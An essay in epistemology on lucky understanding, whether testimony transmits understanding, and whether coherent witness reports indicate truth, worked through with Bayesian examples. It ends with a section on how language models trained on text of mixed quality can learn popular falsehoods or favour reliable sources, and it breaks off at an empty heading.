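Boyd's own example avoids this problem. All the houses in Claudius's neighbourhood are on fire, and he stops at Nero's. A trustworthy electrician, with no impostors nearby, tells him that a faulty breaker box is to blame. Claudius knows something about electricity and correctly works out that the wires overheated and set fire to the wood around them. But the city has fitted every other house with a new kind of breaker box, which starts fires by throwing sparks onto things that Romans keep in their basements. If Claudius had stopped at Livia's house instead, another electrician would have truthfully told him that the breaker box was to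 blame, and he would have wrongly concluded that the wires had overheated.

According to Boyd, Claudius doesn't understand why Nero's house burned down. Someone who understands one case should be able to explain other cases he takes to be similar, but Claudius can't, because he doesn't realise that Nero's house is an exception. Boyd compares him to someone who learns that a chess pawn has just captured "en passant" but doesn't know that pawns can do this only in special circumstances.

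Belkoniene says that Claudius, like Becky with her chestnut, understands the case in front of him and is wrong only about which other cases are like it. He compares Claudius to scientists who study crystals. They thought crystals produce sharp patterns when X-rays pass through them because the atoms repeat at regular intervals. In 1984, Dan Shechtman and his colleagues reported a material that produced sharp patterns although its atoms did not repeat in this way. The old explanation covered fewer materials than scientists had thought, but it was still correct for ordinary crystals, and nobody concluded that scientists had never understood those.

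The comparison shows that someone can understand a thing and be wrong about how far the explanation extends. But the crystallographers were not lucky in the way Claudius was, because nearly all the crystals they studied were ordinary. A closer parallel would be a scientist in a world where almost every crystal is of Shechtman's kind. She assumes that the arrangement of atoms in a crystal repeats, and she happens to pick up one of the few in which it does. It is less obvious that she understands the pattern she sees.

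Here too, the luck would disappear if Claudius were better at judging explanations. If he could tell a good account of a fire from a bad one as Mira does, he would check whether the fire had started along the wires or in the basement, and Livia's house would not have fooled him. But he can explain how an overheated wire burns a house down, and he is right that one burned down Nero's house. That seems enough to say that he understands why it burned down, though he would not be a reliable source on the other houses on the street.

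### Whether ruling out the rival improves understanding

Khalifa can accept that lucky people sometimes understand but maintain that they always understand less well than people who know. In his 2017 book he gives Fiona a colleague, Carmen, who also considers the grounding wire and rules it out with voltmeter readings. He thinks Carmen understands the fire better because she sees more connections, can answer more questions about what would have happened otherwise, has more true beliefs about the fire and has achieved more.

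Belkoniene thinks the comparison is unfair, because Fiona is an experienced firefighter and should have thought of the wire herself, so her mistake may be carelessness rather than bad luck. He therefore changes the story. The city has recently fitted its houses with grounding wires that can't short, and Fiona helped to install some of them. Nero's is the only house that still has the old kind, and the damage hides this from her. Carmen happens to know about the old wire and takes the readings. Now Fiona has good reason to ignore the wire, but her belief is still true by luck.

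Belkoniene argues that in this version the two understand the fire equally well. Fiona knows how an old wire could start a fire and what the voltmeter would have shown if one had. She lacks only the information that this house had an old wire and that it shorted, which would add nothing to her understanding of what actually happened.

That seems right if the question is only why the fire started. But suppose Nero asks whether a new breaker box would have made his house safe. Fiona will say yes, and Carmen will tell him that the grounding wire needed replacing too. Carmen better understands the danger the house was in because she knows about another fault, not because her belief about the breaker box is safer.

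Belkoniene still sees a point in Carmen's checks. On his view, scientists want to understand things and, as a separate aim, to know that their explanations are correct. If the maker of the breaker box went to court and blamed the grounding wire, Carmen could answer with her readings, but Fiona could only say, wrongly, that the house had the new kind of wire.

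## The teacher who does not believe the lesson: gaining understanding from testimony

Unlike Nero's fire officer, who believed what she told him, the teacher in an example by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey doesn't believe what she tells her pupils. Stella teaches fourth grade. She is a devout Christian and a creationist, and thinks the theory of evolution is false. According to Philosophy Now's *Learning from Words*, a review of Lackey's 2008 book, she recognises that the evidence against her view is overwhelming. She thinks a teacher should teach what the evidence supports, so she consults good sources and tells the children, among other things, that humans and apes have a common ancestor. They trust her and believe it.

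Lackey thinks the children now know this but Stella doesn't, because knowing something requires believing it. So the children seem to have gained knowledge from their teacher that she didn't have. Lackey argues that this is possible because hearers learn from a speaker's words, not from the belief behind them. In *Learning from Words*, another review of the book, Zimmerman (2008) agrees that people can learn facts this way, as long as the testimony is reliable, safe and sensitive. Testimony is sensitive if the speaker would not have given it had it been false. Stella's lesson seems to be sensitive, since she would have taught something else if the evidence had pointed elsewhere. The reporter's invented football results are not, because he would have written the same thing whatever had happened on the pitch.

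Some critics reply that Stella merely passes on what biologists know, so someone in the chain still has the knowledge. This may limit what the case proves about testimony, but it gives no reason to doubt that the children know what she teaches them. It is harder to say whether they also understand evolution.

### Why a sentence may not be enough

Many philosophers think that testimony can't provide understanding the way it provides knowledge. Linda Zagzebski holds that a good teacher can at most recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope the student acquires it. Alison Hills is a little less strict, and says that testimony is not usually a good way to gain understanding. Myles Burnyeat pointed out that a schoolboy can know on his teacher's word that certain lines prove a theorem, but he has to see for himself how they fit together.

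Hills explains this by treating understanding as a set of abilities. Boyd (2017), in *Testifying Understanding*, quotes her list. Someone who understands why something is so can:

1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in her own words;
3. work out from the explanation that the thing is so, or probably so;
4. do the same in a similar case, where the explanation is slightly different;
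5. give the right explanation when told only that the thing is so;
6. give the right explanation in a similar case.

If you understand that a window broke because a brick hit it, you can infer that a raindrop would not have broken it. Hills compares this ability to swimming, which hardly anyone learns from a textbook. Even if you believe everything a swimmer tells you about the strokes, you still have to practice in the water to learn.

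### Two pupils and the tides

Suppose a teacher tells Ruth that the moon causes the tides, and leaves it at that. She tells Dan more. The earth is always falling towards the moon, though it also moves sideways and so never gets there. The moon's pull weakens with distance, so it pulls the water on the near side of the earth about 3 per cent harder than it pulls the earth's centre, and the water on the far side about 3 per cent less hard. The near water therefore falls slightly faster than the earth and the far water slightly slower, which leaves a bulge on each side. As the earth turns, a harbour passes through both. (Real seas are messier because continents get in the way, and some places have only one high tide a day.)

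Both pupils now have a true belief about what causes the tides, from someone who knows. If we ask them why there are two high tides a day, Ruth can only repeat what she heard. If she tries to work it out, she will probably imagine the moon drawing the water up beneath it, which would give her one high tide a day. Dan can answer, but he may only be reciting. Checking whether he has Hills's second and fourth abilities is a good way to find out.

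| Question | Ruth | Dan, if he has only memorised the lesson | Dan, if he understands it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why are there two high tides a day? | Can't say | Repeats the teacher's sentences | The harbour passes through two bulges |
| Can you explain that without using the teacher's words? | No | No | Yes |
| What if the earth always kept the same side towards the moon? | Can't say | Can't say | The bulges would stay in the same places, so the moon would no longer make the sea rise and fall |
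| The sun pulls the earth about 180 times harder than the moon does. Why does it raise smaller tides? | Can't say | Can't say | It is so far away that its pull is almost the same on both sides of the earth |

The last question is especially useful because a pupil who has learned only that the moon's pull causes tides would expect the sun's tides to be enormous, when they are a little less than half as large as the moon's.

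The teacher tells Dan the same thing in the last two columns. If Dan understands in only one of them, the difference must come from him, as Hills and Zagzebski would expect.

### Easy understanding

The problem with this argument is that its examples are hard to understand. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, describes waiting on a platform at Paddington when a voice announced that a passenger's illness had delayed the train to King's Cross. Everyone on the platform then understood why the train was late. After hearing that one sentence, they could have put the explanation in their own words and predicted a delay if someone had fallen ill on another line, so they pass Hills's tests.

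They could do this because they already knew how trains and stations work. Boyd says new information can "slot in" to connections a person has already grasped. A baseball fan who wonders why a pitcher deliberately let a strong batter walk to first base may need to hear only that the next batter is weak. Boyd calls this understanding easy *for her*, since someone who had never seen a game would need a much longer explanation. Similarly, a physics student who had never thought about tides might need only one sentence about the moon's uneven pull.

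Pritchard holds that understanding is an achievement, so he could object that the passengers achieved nothing. Boyd replies that a long putt is an achievement for a champion golfer, even though he finds it easy, because he worked for years to acquire the skill. This defends the physics student well but does little for the passengers. Boyd accepts that they may not count, since he needs only some cases in which testimony gives understanding directly, and the experts provide them.

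Grimm goes further and denies that knowledge differs from understanding in this respect. Pessimists think that passing on understanding is always like handing someone a corkscrew in pieces, which is hardly giving them a corkscrew. But knowledge needs some assembly too. Someone who hears that phonemes can take variant allophones learns nothing about language unless she knows what those words mean. Grimm concludes that both knowledge and understanding pass easily to people who are ready for them and with difficulty, or not at all, to people who aren't.

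He is right that testimony is never enough by itself, but this doesn't fully explain the case of Burnyeat's schoolboy. Someone who doesn't know what "allophone" means has failed to take in what the speaker said, whereas the schoolboy may take in every line of the proof, and know that it is a proof, and still not see why the theorem is true. Following what a trustworthy speaker says is enough for knowledge but sometimes not for understanding. So pessimists can keep the claim that understanding often requires more from the hearer than knowledge does, and give up the claim that nobody can get understanding from testimony.

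### Whether understanding travels as knowledge does

Paulina Sliwa has a simpler reason for optimism. In *Knowing and understanding* (2013), she argues that to understand something is just to know it. On her later view, as stated in Palmira's *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, you understand why something is so if and only if you know enough about why it is so. People get knowledge from one another all the time, so they can get understanding the same way.

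On this view Ruth understands a little about the tides and Dan understands more, because he knows more. That seems fair, but the view is harder to apply to the Dan who memorised the lesson. Someone who agrees with Sliwa could say that he knows his teacher's sentences are true without really knowing what they mean. The schoolboy is again a problem. Perhaps he doesn't know how the third line of the proof follows from the second. But his teacher can tell him that it does, and by what rule, and he can know this on her word and still not see it, and telling him more doesn't seem to help.

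Sliwa also describes understanding as a *way* of knowing. This may help with the schoolboy, who would know the connection but not in the way that amounts to understanding. But then it no longer follows that people can gain understanding from testimony just because they can gain other knowledge from it. Boyd similarly notes that even if understanding is a kind of knowledge, it might be a kind that people can't get from testimony.

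Palmira argues that knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, also argues against reducing understanding to knowledge, because we judge whether someone knows something by how she came to believe it, but whether she understands it by what she has achieved. This fits Stella's class well. The children all heard the same careful lesson, so if one of them knows that humans and apes have a common ancestor, they probably all do, but some may understand evolution much better than others. Morita's view fits lucky cases less well, if Grimm is right about the invented history of the Comanche.

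### What Stella can give without having it

It is still unclear whether Stella herself understands evolution. *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* (Malfatti, 2019) approaches this question through a similar teacher, Lilith, who thinks that global warming is natural and will reverse itself. Her principal asks her to teach a seminar on climate change, so she reads the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and explains them accurately. On a school trip to the Alps, she could point to a glacier, explain why it is retreating, and say roughly what will happen to it if emissions don't fall.

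According to Malfatti, Lilith understands the *theory* of human-caused climate change but not climate change itself. Factivists can explain this easily, because Lilith has false beliefs about why the planet is warming. Malfatti thinks non-factivists can explain it too, because Lilith is aware of two rival explanations and believes the one she has less reason to accept. She also disagrees with nearly all the experts, though she is not an expert herself.

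Lilith tells her pupils that human activity is warming the planet, without adding "according to the theory" to each sentence, and they assume that she believes it, as hearers normally do. So they learn the theory from her and also come to believe it, which she never did. Malfatti concludes that they can understand climate change even though their teacher doesn't.

Hills's abilities do little to distinguish Lilith from her pupils. In class, she would demonstrate every ability on the list, probably with better answers than theirs. She would fail only outside school, where she would sincerely give a wrong explanation of the retreating glacier. Dellsén thinks his string theorist Carrie understands the world through a theory that she uses but doesn't believe, so he might say that Lilith understands climate change too. But Carrie merely has doubts about string theory, and nothing in her story suggests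 that she would use a rival theory to explain things outside work. Lilith would, so Malfatti's verdict on her seems right even if Dellsén is right about Carrie.

Critics could say of Lilith what they said of Stella, that she passes on what others have already understood. Malfatti therefore extends the example. Lilith's sister, who studies animal behaviour in India, tells her that rats are multiplying in the south of the country, and no scientist has explained why. Lilith works out that *if* the theory is right, fast warming and a shortage of water may have killed the cats that hunt the rats. She tells her pupils this, and Malfatti asks us to suppose that she is right. Her pupils would then be the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

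The example shows that someone can reason well with a theory she rejects. It shows less clearly that Lilith's pupils understand, because she has only a plausible guess. If a disease had killed the cats, she would have told the class the same story. Her pupils are rather like the readers in Grimm's example, who rely on a shoddy historian who happened to be right. Malfatti could fix this by having the sister check what killed the cats.

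Stella doesn't need any such discovery to teach her pupils well. Suppose she tells them about the finches on one of the Galápagos islands during the drought of 1977. Most of the seeds left were large and hard, birds with deep beaks were better at cracking them, and the next generation had deeper beaks on average. She asks what would happen if heavy rain brought back the small seeds. A child who answers that the beaks would probably get smaller again has drawn the parallel conclusion in a changed case. Stella can set that question, mark the answer and help a child who gets it wrong without believing any of it.

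### A textbook with mistakes in it

Stella's lessons are accurate, but most people also learn from sources that are partly wrong. Here is a short textbook chapter on tides:

1. The moon pulls the near side of the earth harder than the far side and so raises a bulge of water on each.
2. The sun does the same, but its bulges are a little less than half as high.
3. High tides are about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, because the moon moves along its orbit while the earth turns.
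4. Tides are largest at half moon.
5. The largest tides in the world, in Canada's Bay of Fundy, are about 9 metres from low water to high.

The last two claims are false. A reader who understands the first two can catch the mistake about the half moon. At new moon and full moon the sun, the earth and the moon are nearly in line, so the sun's bulges add to the moon's. At half moon the sun and moon are at right angles as seen from the earth, so their bulges partly cancel. If the moon's effect is 1 and the sun's is 0.46, the total is 1.46 when they line up and 0.54 at half moon. So in this simple picture the tides should be smallest at half moon, and nearly three times as large at new and full moon. A reader who has only memorised the chapter won't notice anything wrong. Neither reader can catch the mistake about the Bay of Fundy, where the tides reach about 16 metres, because nothing else in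 the chapter bears on the figure.

*On Understanding and Testimony* (Malfatti 2019) gives an account of understanding that suits the first reader. On this account, you understand a fact when it fits into the web of things you already believe or accept. It fails to fit if you could not have expected it, if it contradicts something else in the web, or if it has no connection to the rest. The half-moon claim contradicts the first two claims. The Bay of Fundy figure is barely connected to the others, so neither reader has reason to object to it.

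You can notice a contradiction without knowing which belief to give up, though. In one of Malfatti's examples, a student firmly believes that Louis XVI had absolute power and then hears from his teacher that a court sentenced the king to death. These conflict, because an absolute monarch is above the law. The new claim is true and the old belief is out of date, since the French had abolished the monarchy some months before they tried him. Likewise, the reader of the chapter could keep the half-moon claim and decide that the sun raises no bulges.

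Malfatti suggests two ways to check. The first is to see whether your beliefs let you predict things and get around in the world. The reader can compare a month of tide tables with the phases of the moon, and for most harbours she will find the largest tides shortly after new and full moon. The second is to compare your beliefs with those of other people, especially experts. Malfatti thinks we need these checks because a false picture can also fit together well. Ptolemy's circles, for example, would make sense of everything a beginner in astronomy has seen Mars do.

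Pessimists about testimony can say that the careful reader's understanding came from her own reasoning, since the other reader had the same chapter and got much less from it. Boyd and Grimm can reply that she was ready to learn from the chapter, and that this is all anyone needs. Both sides are partly right, but the chapter itself gave her much of what she needed to correct it. If its author had left out the first two claims, she would probably have believed the one about the half moon.

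If understanding is knowledge, as Sliwa thinks, the other reader may understand less than his true beliefs suggest. Two of the five claims are false and he can't tell which, so it is doubtful that he knows the other three on the author's word alone. On Kvanvig's view, it doesn't matter where the reader got his beliefs, but he still doesn't understand much because he hasn't connected them. The careful reader has a good claim to understanding on both views. Unlike someone who trusts a book that is true by accident, she has her own reasons for the first three claims, and she would have noticed some of the mistakes the author could have made about them.

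She still has the wrong figure for the height of the tide in the Bay of Fundy. Thinking about the moon won't correct it, because the height there depends on the shape of the bay. She could look it up in a second textbook, which would help unless its author had copied the figure from the first.

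## Witnesses who agree: when coherence is a sign of truth

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why it helps when a second source agrees with the first. He imagined witnesses who are not very reliable but independently tell the same story. Each report alone may do little to confirm the story, which may also have been improbable to begin with. But people who were guessing or lying would probably have told different stories. As quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, Lewis says that "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". He compares its improbability to that of repeatedly drawing the only white marble from a very large lot.

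### Ten suspects

Suppose one of ten people committed a burglary, and before hearing any witnesses we think each is equally likely to have done it. Each witness names one person. Whoever the burglar is, a witness names the right person with probability 0.3 and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, so the chance of naming any particular innocent person is 0.7/9, or about 0.078. Suppose also that, given who did it, each witness's answer is independent of the others'.

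If every witness so far has named Smith, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that Smith is guilty:

P(guilty | reports) = P(guilty) × P(reports | guilty) / [P(guilty) × P(reports | guilty) + P(innocent) × P(reports | innocent)]

After one witness names Smith, the probability that he is guilty is (0.1 × 0.3) / (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.078), or about 0.30. After two, it is (0.1 × 0.3²) / (0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.078²), or about 0.62. After three, it is about 0.86. Although each witness is wrong seven times out of ten, three who agree are probably right, because a witness is nearly four times as likely to name Smith if he is guilty as if he is innocent.

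Lewis stresses that a false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from. If there were a thousand suspects and each witness still had a 0.3 chance of being right, one witness would again leave the probability at 0.30, but two who agreed would raise it to more than 0.99. Two people who pick wrong names at random from such a long list will hardly ever pick the same one.

### Copying, guessing and shared mistakes

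The result depends on the assumptions about the witnesses. The table gives the probability that the person they all name is guilty.

| The witnesses | One | Two agree | Three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right with probability 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Later witnesses copy the first | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Each names one of the ten at random | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Every mistaken witness names the same innocent person | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

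If the later witnesses copy the first, they will agree with him whether he is right or wrong, so their agreement adds nothing. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, quotes Lewis's remark that if this were not so, unreliable reporters would serve the truth when they "fudged their stories into agreement". Olsson adds that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without removing it. A strong influence nearly removes it. If there is an even chance that the second witness simply copied the first, their agreement raises the probability that their report is true only from 0.30 to 0.34. This is a reason for caution about agreement within any large collection of documents, such as a language model's training corpus, in which people may have copied one claim many times.

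Lewis and Laurence BonJour disagreed about whether agreement can help when the witnesses are no better than chance. Lewis thought that each report needs at least a little credibility of its own. BonJour, who in 1985 defended the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together, replied that independence is enough, because truth-telling would eventually be the only explanation of the agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a proof against BonJour, first due to Michael Huemer, that if two reports are independent in the sense used above and neither alone changes the probability of what it reports, their agreement doesn't change it either.

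The burglary case shows why. Three people who name suspects at random are unlikely to agree, but their agreement would be equally surprising whether the person they named was guilty or innocent. An investigator might well doubt that they were guessing. But if she thought from the start that they might have seen something, then each report already had a little credibility, as Lewis required. Huemer later withdrew his objection to BonJour because he came to think that it defined both independence and lack of credibility incorrectly. He found other definitions under which reports that look worthless can support each other, though those definitions don't guarantee that they always will.

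In the more dangerous case in the last row of the table, one innocent person looks guilty, perhaps because he has a criminal record, and every witness who is wrong names him. The investigator thinks he is equally likely to be any of the nine innocent suspects. Two witnesses both name the burglar with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and both name that innocent person with probability 0.7² = 0.49, so the person they agree on is guilty with probability 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16. If three witnesses agree, the probability is about 0.07, which is lower than before anyone testified. If two witnesses disagreed, each of the people they named would be guilty with probability 0.5. If three witnesses split two to one, the person named only once would be guilty with probability 0.7.

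Although these witnesses have not talked to one another, they are not independent by Lewis's own definition, which requires that if the story is false, one witness's telling it doesn't make another more likely to tell it. If Smith is innocent, the chance that the second witness names him is about 8 per cent, but it rises to 70 per cent once the first witness has named him, because Smith must then be the one who looks guilty.

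In most real cases, mistakes are probably partly shared and partly scattered. Suppose half of the mistaken witnesses name the popular innocent and the others choose at random among the remaining eight. Two who agree are then right with probability 0.40, three with probability 0.38 and four with probability 0.35. Adding witnesses doesn't help in the long run because 35 per cent of them name the popular innocent and only 30 per cent name the burglar. Agreement among many witnesses is a good sign of truth only if witnesses tell the truth more often than they tell any *one* falsehood. For centuries nearly everyone who looked at the sky agreed that the earth stood still. Most of them had learned this from others, but even those who judged for themselves were misled in the same way, because they were all watching the sky from the moving earth.

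### Why no measure of coherence always tracks the truth

Witnesses can also support one another without saying the same thing. In Olsson's example, one says that John was at the scene of a robbery, another that he has a gun, and a third that he put a large sum in the bank soon afterwards. Ideally, we could measure how well such claims fit together so that, of any two sets of claims from equally good, independent witnesses, the more coherent set would be more likely to be true. Philosophers call such a measure truth-conducive.

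One proposal, the overlap measure, calculates coherence by dividing the probability that all the claims are true by the probability that at least one is. Another, from Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Both have counterexamples. For the overlap measure, suppose two people report that a die came up one. They agree completely, so the overlap is 1. If instead 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports a one or a two, the overlap is only 1/2, but anyone would be more confident that the die came up one.

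In *The Impossibility of Coherence*, Olsson (2005) proves that the problem is general. In his model, each witness is either completely reliable or picks at random, and we don't know which. The witnesses to the burglary fit this model exactly if each has a 2/9 chance of knowing who did it and otherwise picks at random from all ten suspects. The table compares these witnesses with witnesses to a crime with only two suspects.

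| Chance that each witness knows | Two agree, two suspects | Two agree, ten suspects |
|---|---|---|
| 2/9 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 1/2 | 0.90 | 0.93 |

With poor witnesses, agreement about one of ten suspects is less likely to be right than agreement about one of two, because each suspect was less likely to be guilty in the first place. With better witnesses, it is more likely to be right, because two people rarely pick the same one of ten by accident. A measure of coherence, as Olsson defines it, depends on the claims and not on how good the witnesses are, so it has to rank the two agreements the same way in both cases. Shogenji's measure gives 10 for the agreement about ten suspects and 2 for the other, which is the wrong order when the witnesses are poor. The opposite order would be wrong when they are better. Olsson shows that any measure that distinguishes between such agreements will rank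 them wrongly at some chance of the witnesses being reliable.

Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, prove a similar result for witnesses who say different things. For each witness, let x be the chance of making the report if it is false, divided by the chance of making it if it is true. A witness with an x of 1 is worthless, and one with an x near 0 is excellent. If three independent witnesses have the same x, the probability that all three reports are true is

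a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³)

where a₀ is the probability, before anyone reports, that none of the claims is false, a₁ that exactly one is, and so on. Bovens and Hartmann compare two sets of claims:

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None false | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability that all are true, x = 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
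| Probability that all are true, x = 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Good witnesses are unlikely to make two mistakes between them, so the chance that exactly one claim is false matters most, and that chance is lower in the second set. Worse witnesses may well make two mistakes, and the second set is very likely to contain two false claims. The ranking therefore reverses, even though the chance that all three claims were true was the same for both sets at the start.

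Coherence theorists can reply that a measure may rank two sets as equally coherent whenever the quality of the witnesses decides which set is more probable, and so never give a wrong answer (Meijs and Douven 2006, *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*). Olsson makes the same point against Bovens and Hartmann, whose proof doesn't exclude such ties. Bovens and Hartmann themselves would rather say that some sets can't be compared for coherence at all. Both replies save the principle, but we then can't use it to decide which set is more probable in the difficult cases.

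Meijs and Douven also suggest comparing only sets whose individual claims were equally likely to begin with, and they know of no counterexample to the principle under that restriction. This looks promising, but the Stanford Encyclopedia warns that continuing to add such restrictions may make coherence track truth by definition.

A more modest reply is that coherence only needs to be right most of the time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Staffan Angere used computer simulations to show that, for almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually more probable. Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, propose a new measure that tracks truth better than its rivals, and argue that coherence is probably the best guide we have when more direct evidence is missing. This seems the best reply, since detectives don't need a rule without exceptions. But how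 often coherence is right in a simulation depends on the kinds of witnesses simulated, and these simulations did not include witnesses who share their mistakes.

Agreement can still be evidence, since two independent witnesses raise the probability that Smith is guilty from 0.30 to 0.62. But the theorems cast doubt on Lewis's hope that coherence alone could establish a high probability, even if we know only that the sources have *some* credibility. Two witnesses who agree on one of ten suspects are right with probability 0.93 if each has an even chance of knowing, but only 0.14 if each has a one in fifty chance. Enough witnesses would make up for this, but it would take 24 of the less reliable ones, all independent and in agreement, to raise the probability above 0.9.

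### Coherence and understanding

On Kvanvig's account, understanding consists partly in seeing how one's beliefs fit together. Even if this is right, coherent beliefs may be poor evidence that a person understands. Similarly, a heartbeat is part of being healthy but is poor evidence of health, because most ill people have one too.

Suppose that a hundred people have read about the Comanche and that fifty of them understand how the Comanche came to dominate the plains. All fifty have a coherent picture of what happened. So do forty of the others, because they read well-written books that were wrong. If we learn only that a reader's picture is coherent, the chance that she understands rises from 50 per cent to 50/90, or about 56 per cent. If only five of the others had a coherent picture, it would rise to 91 per cent. Coherence is therefore good evidence of understanding only where people who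 are wrong seldom have it. (Anyone who thinks that understanding needs no truth will find it much better evidence, since there is less for a coherent picture to lack.)

Authors try to make their books coherent, whether or not they have the facts right. The reader of an invented history may have hundreds of beliefs that support one another, but they all come from the person who made it up. Michael Huemer makes a related point in *Against Coherence*, his review of Olsson's book of that name. He says that a witness can't make an improbable story much more coherent by repeating it, but that it is impressive when several sources tell the same story. An invented history, however long, is like the single witness.

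Incoherence is more informative than coherence. In the example, any reader whose picture does not fit together is one of the fifty who don't understand. Incoherence is less decisive evidence in real life, because an expert can hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. Still, someone who finds a contradiction in her beliefs learns that at least one of them is false, and she would learn rather little from finding none.

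Malfatti's advice to compare one's beliefs with other people's is therefore most useful when those people could easily have disagreed. A classmate who read the same chapter on tides will probably have the same picture, including its mistakes. The reader who caught the mistake about the half moon would learn more from a month of tide tables, because they are based on measurements of the sea, not on the chapter.

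## Language models trained on text of mixed quality: right answers from unreliable sources

On 7 November 1940 the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State twisted apart in a wind of about 42 miles an hour. Generations of physics students learned that resonance destroyed it, because eddies forming behind the deck pushed it at the rate at which it naturally swung. Billah and Scanlan (1991), in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows bridge failure, and undergraduate physics textbooks*, objected that the eddies would have pushed the deck about once a second, while it was twisting only once every five seconds. Engineers blame flutter instead. As the deck twisted, the steady wind pressed on it differently, which twisted it further.

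When textbooks copy a story from one another, their agreement adds no evidence that it is true, just as with witnesses who copy each other. Language models, which are programs that produce text, learn from such textbooks, from engineers' papers, and from web pages by people who have read one or the other. So a student who asks why the bridge fell may get the right answer from a model that has also learned the wrong one.

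### Learning from a mixed library

Developers first train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a corpus that often runs to trillions of words. Training gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections in a large network to improve these predictions (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). Correctly predicting a false sentence counts as much as correctly predicting a true one.

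Suppose the corpus contains 100 passages about the bridge:

| Author | Blames resonance | Blames flutter |
|---|---|---|
| 80 popular writers | 72 | 8 |
| 20 engineers | 2 | 18 |

A model that has learned these proportions but has no clue about who is writing should give resonance a probability of 74 per cent. If the text so far reads like an engineer's report, the model should give flutter a probability of 90 per cent. A model therefore predicts better if it picks up clues about the author, which are often also clues about whether the author is right.

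Developers then train the model further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers. If those people know about flutter, this training can make the engineers' explanation the model's usual answer.

Some philosophers, including Pritchard (2026) in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, deny that language models believe or understand anything. Others think that these models literally answer questions and so must have beliefs. Anything said here about what a model understands therefore holds only if models can understand. The student can understand, though, and the main question is what she gains by trusting a model.

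### Popular mistakes and larger models

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested what models had picked up from common misconceptions, using 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health, law and superstition. They point out that a model can give a false answer because it has learned too little. For example, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, multiplied 1241 by 123 and got 14,812 instead of 152,643. But a model can also answer falsely because it has learned its corpus well and the falsehood is common there, which they call an imitative falsehood. They expected larger models, which predict text better, to get more multiplications right and to produce more imitative falsehoods.

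The results were consistent with this. In one family, the largest model was 17 per cent less truthful than one sixty times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model generated a true but useless remark about glass, while the largest generated the claim that you would have seven years of bad luck. The best model gave truthful answers to 58 per cent of the questions, against 94 per cent for a person with internet access. Larger models did better on questions with the same wording patterns but no misconception behind them, so the wording probably did not cause the false answers.

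The 58 per cent figure is a poor guide to performance on everyday questions, because Lin and colleagues dropped many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little. The larger models gave more informative answers as well as more false ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that making models bigger was a less promising way to make them truthful than training them to do something other than imitate text, which chatbot developers now do routinely.

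### Clues to a reliable source

If most of a corpus is wrong about the bridge, a model needs some way to favour the accurate minority. Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that it can use similarities among accurate writers. Someone who is right about flutter is more likely to be right about vaccines, and may write like other accurate writers. A model could learn this style from topics where the truth is common and apply it to topics where the truth is rare.

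Joshi and colleagues tested the idea with invented authors who wrote out sums. In one corpus, an author who was right about one arithmetical operation tended to be right about the others, while in another, accuracy on one operation was unrelated to accuracy on the rest. Only models trained on the first corpus could separate true sums from false ones on new combinations of author and operation. They also found that training a real model on correct answers about some topics made it more truthful about others.

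Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a model on sentences that stated who each alias stood for. Each sentence began with one of two tags, which were random strings of characters. They also trained the model on questions and answers about the aliases, which agreed with the sentences that carried one tag and disagreed with those that carried the other. They then trained it on tagged sentences about new aliases, without any questions. When asked about the new aliases, the model relied more on sentences with the tag that had been reliable before.

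No one had told the model what the tags meant, so this is quite a good imitation of learning whom to believe. But "reliable" here means only that the sentences with one tag agreed with the questions and answers. If the questions and answers had contained the errors, the same training would have taught the model to rely on the wrong tag.

Bad text can also use up a model's capacity to store facts. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies. The useful ones appeared many times, and the rest, which stood for junk, appeared once each. When junk made up seven eighths of the text, a model of the same size could store up to twenty times fewer useful facts. Putting a label such as a website's name in front of the useful biographies recovered much of the loss, although nothing in the training identified that site as the useful source.

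This sorting does not catch everything. A 2025 study by Alber and colleagues found that medical models were more likely to produce harmful errors when as little as one token (a word or part of one) in 100,000 of their training text was misinformation. The affected models scored as well as the others on the usual medical tests, so a high overall score doesn't show that a model is right about the particular drug a patient is asking about. They caught about nine tenths of the harmful output by comparing it with a separate database of medical relationships.

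It is also unclear whether models learn to distinguish true statements from false ones. Millière and Buckner describe experiments in which Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested small programs that other researchers had trained to detect, from a model's internal activity, whether a statement was true. The programs did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, perhaps because they had learned to recognise simple positive sentences of the kind found on Wikipedia.

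### Right answers with faulty working

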